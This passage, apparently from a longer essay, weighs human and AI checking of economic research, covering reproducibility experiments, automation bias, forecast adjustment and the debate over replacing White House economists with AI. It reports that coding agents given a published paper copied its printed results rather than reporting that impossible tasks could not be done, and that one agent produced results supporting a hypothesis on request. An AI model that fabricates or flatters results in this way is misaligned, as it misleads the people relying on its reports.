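| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with access to ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the study's claims, as a wrongly constructed variable might. The difference is only just significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049) but clearer after adjusting for the event, the software and the team members' experience (p = 0.006). The two groups did not differ significantly on minor errors or robustness checks.

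It is not clear why access to ChatGPT was associated with finding fewer major errors, since the AI-assisted teams were free to ignore it. Over-reliance is an obvious possible explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), supported it by reporting that AI-assisted teams that wrote more prompts found fewer errors, but the pattern is reversed in the published version. Neither pattern is causal evidence. The number of minor errors found also changed between versions, from 1.42 to 1.00 for teams without AI and from 0.94 to 1.40 for AI-assisted teams, but the gap in major errors remained.

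The earlier version also found the human advantage only among teams using Stata, a statistics program popular with economists. ChatGPT could run Python code itself but not Stata code, so some AI-assisted teams may have spent time on a tool poorly suited to their task.

The participants' impressions are unreliable. In focus groups the following year, members of AI-assisted teams said AI had sped up their work, but on average their teams had taken 11 minutes longer to reproduce the results than teams without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

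### Most errors went unnoticed

All three groups missed most of the known errors, with the average team missing 85%. Brodeur and colleagues report differences between the groups that imply teams without AI missed roughly 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. The teams had other tasks to complete on the same day, and the organizers offered co-authorship regardless of performance. A paid checker with a week for the job might do much better, though few reviewers of an inflation briefing have that long.

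Academic referees have a similar record. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues tested found 60% of planted errors. These figures weaken any case for human review that assumes people are good at spotting mistakes in finished work. They don't show that AI is the better reviewer, because the papers and the types of error differed.

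A person can catch errors that an AI checker misses, even if the AI catches more overall. If the AI misses 40% of errors and the person misses 70%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 28% (0.4 × 0.7). This benefit is lost if the person looks only at what the AI has flagged, so a reviewer should read the work before seeing the AI's comments. The AI-assisted teams of 2024 showed no sign of catching more errors than people without AI.

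### What changed after 2024

The AI-led teams' 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested newer agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, without human help. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and reproduced 78% of the papers in full. Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right and reproduced 35.8% of the papers in full. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest part of a comparable test. None of the 54 papers was in economics, though there is no obvious reason economists' code would be much harder to run.

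The study also found that an agent can become a worse checker when it sees the expected answer. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. Without the published paper, both agents recognized all ten as impossible. When the researchers added the paper, Claude Code recognized only 63% and Codex 90%, because the agents tended to copy the printed result instead of reporting that they could not produce it. Access to the paper did slightly improve their overall scores. An institution that uses an agent to recompute a draft's figures should therefore withhold those figures until the agent has finished.

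Running code is easier than finding its errors, and nobody seems to have repeated the search for coding errors with human teams and 2026 agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a newer randomized study in which people reproduced results from 20 papers with and without an agent based on GPT-5.4. The study had only five participants, all among the paper's authors, so it provides little evidence about reviewers in general.

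### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An economist with this bias might notice that an AI system's unemployment forecast looks odd, assume it accounts for something they overlooked, and pass it on.

People can also trust a model too little, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. In five studies, participants saw forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither, and then chose whose future forecasts would determine their reward. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. These studies used numerical models, and people may react differently to a language model that generates apologies and explanations.

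Trusting AI more or less across the board corrects neither habit. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI results are wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything publishes all 10 errors. A second reviewer, recently embarrassed by an error from the system, rejects half of the results at random, which stops 5 errors but also discards 45 correct results. A third rejects 8 of the wrong results and 9 of the correct ones, stopping more errors than the second while rejecting far fewer results. An institution can tell these reviewers apart only if it records how often they reject correct results as well as how often they catch errors.

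Brodeur and colleagues cite research from other fields that found people working with AI often did no better than AI alone, and sometimes did worse because they trusted it too much or too little. So adding a human reviewer to an accurate system can make the final result less accurate.

### When does adjusting a forecast help?

Economists usually adjust a numerical forecast rather than accept or reject it outright. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied when such adjustments help, using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies whose planners adjusted computer forecasts of demand. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward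 ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

Some algebra shows how a well-meant adjustment can do harm. If e is the forecast error before the adjustment and a is the adjustment, the squared error changes by

(e − a)² − e² = a × (a − 2e)

An adjustment to a forecast helps only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the original error. Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 2.4%, staff raise this to 2.8%, and inflation turns out to be 2.5%. The staff have increased the error from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, even though they were right that the forecast was too low.

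Planners probably made large adjustments when they had specific information that the computer lacked, such as a coming sales promotion, and small ones when a number only seemed slightly off. The Bank of England's record fits this explanation. Its published inflation forecasts clearly beat those from COMPASS run without human adjustment only for the current quarter, when staff have plenty of fresh information.

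Letting people adjust a model's forecasts also makes them more willing to use it. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. For an institution whose economists distrust a good model, allowing small adjustments may be worth some loss of accuracy. The institution could also discourage tinkering by setting a minimum size for adjustments and requiring a specific reason for each. That rule seems sensible given the supply-chain evidence, but sales of individual products are not much like GDP, so an institution should check its own record first.

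### Reviewing when the machine is faster

AI also puts reviewers under pressure by producing more for them to read. An economist who spends eight hours a day reviewing briefings could give each one an hour when there were 8, but only 12 minutes if AI agents deliver 40.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in a pilot where teams with access to Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot had to write an empirical paper to a deadline. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Team members also worked with AI in private sessions, which made it hard to keep a shared understanding of the project. The evidence comes from logs, the papers and participants' reflections, so it is more useful for identifying the problem than for estimating how common it is. No experiment seems to have measured how many AI errors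 economists miss as a deadline gets closer.

One response is to reserve human attention for a few decisions. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two ways of running empirical studies with AI agents, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one version, the agents did everything without stopping. In the other, the agents proposed and interpreted, but fixed code prepared the data and ran the estimates, and a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for identifying cause and effect, and publication. Each version completed 100 runs on four health and population datasets, and three experts judged the results.

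| Share of runs | Without checkpoints | With checkpoints and fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible with the data | 37% | 83% |
| Credible strategy for identifying causes | 31% | 65% |
| Text consistent with the estimates | 29% | 78% |
| At least one critical failure | 72% | 16% |

The human reviewers account for only part of this large improvement, because the second version also replaced AI-written code with fixed code. A further 80 runs suggested that the code and the checkpoints each helped. Zhu and colleagues were testing their own system and did not measure how long the reviewers spent or whether different reviewers would have agreed.

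Even with checkpoints, 35% of the runs lacked a credible identification strategy, which would worry an economist who wanted to base a policy on those studies. Apparently not every weak strategy counted as a critical failure, so the 16% needs careful reading. A person could also refuse to approve a run with a serious defect, which prevents a bad paper without producing a good one.

The failure rate fell most, from 88% to 16%, on a register of people in Qing-dynasty China, the dataset that appears least in published research, and least, from 64% to 20%, on a modern survey of older Chinese adults. If this pattern is real, people should concentrate on unfamiliar data. But each group had 25 runs, so the 28-point difference between the two improvements has a standard error of about 16 points and could be due to chance.

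Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for dividing a reviewer's limited attention between checkpoints and general oversight of the project. The best share to spend on the checkpoint at a given stage is

λ = (1/A) × ln(χ × n × A/Z)

where n is the number of alternative drafts the AI produces at that stage, A and Z measure how productive attention is at the checkpoint and in general oversight, and χ is higher when the drafts' quality varies less. With A = 4, Z = 2 and χ = 1, the reviewer should spend 17% of their attention on the checkpoint if there is one draft and 58% if there are five. If χ × n × A is no larger than Z, the checkpoint is not worth having. The direction of this result follows from an assumption that extra drafts create a burden only checkpoints can reduce, and the experiment did not test the formula itself.

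### Would AI replace 20 White House economists?

The argument over who should do this reviewing became public in October 2026, when Jason Furman told Axios that if he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) again, he would use AI systems instead of hiring 20 economists. After criticism, he proposed an "AI-intensive CEA with only a skeleton staff", according to a Mint column by Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve and council economist. Furman said he could not justify junior jobs in which AI could do most of the work, and conceded that these would have included his own first job at the council.

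Furman's case doesn't depend entirely on AI being as reliable as he says, because human checkers miss many errors, as the experiments above show. The council's staff also made mistakes, and Sahm writes that one she made under time pressure still haunts her.

Her main objection is about where senior economists come from. As Irwin reports, she pointed out that Furman's former staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab, run economic policy at the Treasury and serve in later administrations. This shows that council jobs lead to important careers, but not how much people learned in them, because the council hires economists who would probably have done well anyway. A fairer comparison would be with applicants who were narrowly rejected.

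Still, she may be right about the profession even if Furman is right about the council. An office that trains a junior economist pays for the training, but much of the benefit goes to the economist's later employers. If every office reasons as Furman does, each may save money while the supply of experienced reviewers shrinks. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, finds it empowering that a senior person no longer has to depend on anyone, but worries that there will be too few young experts to replace the old ones.

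### Do people who rely on AI learn less?

The dispute over junior posts depends partly on whether people learn less when AI does their work. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 students, described by the marketing site Martech Zone. Students with unrestricted access to AI did 48% better while they had it, but after losing it they did 17% worse than students who had never used it. A version designed to keep students thinking improved their performance by 127% while they used it and left no such deficit afterwards.

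If junior economists respond in the same way, the design of the job matters more than whether it involves AI. A junior who drafts a forecast, compares it with the AI's and explains the differences might learn much more than one who only approves the AI's drafts. But schoolwork has known answers, and the experiment tested students soon after using AI, whereas an economist's judgement develops over years. Nobody seems to have tested whether economists who rely on AI become worse at forecasting, coding or reviewing.

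There is also little evidence that a course can replace experience. In the peer-review trials, training hardly improved reviewers' ability to find errors. The AI-assisted teams in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment had an hour's compulsory training in ChatGPT and still found fewer major errors than the teams without ChatGPT. Those with more experience of AI seemed to find errors faster, but the groups were too small to be sure. Reviewers would probably improve if they regularly learned which errors they had missed, as forecasters learn how far off they were when the official figures come out. Most reviewers never get that feedback, because nobody knows about the errors that got through.

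### Context, dissent and demand

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, argues against replacing staff for a different reason. He says the council's work is closely tailored to the president, who wants to know how a data release fits the administration's agenda or that day's trip to Iowa. He thinks AI is bad at sensing what an audience wants and probably always will be, though he admits he is far from an expert.

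Two studies give Bernstein some indirect support. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites one in which agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on product development, AI mainly improved professionals' ideas, while human judgement was still valuable for choosing between them. Neither study involved advice to a government. An AI system might also do better if staff told it about the trip and the agenda. And if context is the main thing missing, an experienced chair could supply it, so Bernstein's argument is a stronger defence of the chair's job, which Furman also considers safe, than of the 20 junior jobs.

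Sahm's point about dissent is harder for Furman to answer. The council's chair and members are political appointees who share the president's priorities. Many of the staff are on leave from universities or the Federal Reserve, and she says they are more willing to object to a bad idea because they have less to lose. With AI and few staff, most of the reviewing would fall to people with a political interest in the answer. That matters because AI agents can be too accommodating, as Claude Code was in the immigration experiment when the researchers asked for results that supported the hypothesis. But Sahm's claim about staff rests on her own experience, and a chair could instruct a second AI system to argue against every proposal.

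She adds that the newest economists are often the best at noticing when something doesn't make sense, because they have not yet absorbed all of the profession's assumptions. If so, they would help counter the bias towards conventional results that theory can give a reviewer. Brodeur and colleagues' teams included students and professors, but the experiment compared ways of using AI, not levels of seniority, so it can't show whether she is right.

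Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the health department, disputes the idea that AI reduces the need for economists. He built AI tools at two federal offices and says that both then needed more economists, because faster and better research increased demand for it. If AI cuts the time an economist spends on a study from 40 hours to 20, an office that used to produce 10 studies a year needs more economists only if people now want more than 20 studies a year.

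Mulligan gives no figures for his offices, and his experience may not apply to the council. A health department has thousands of rules and programmes that economists could study if doing so were cheaper. The council mainly advises one president, who can read only so many memos. Sahm suggests that the council could use the time it saves to check its work more thoroughly, for example by asking the researchers it cites whether their views have changed. She thinks AI could also provide an extra round of checks, so she and Furman disagree less about the tools than about how many people should work with them.
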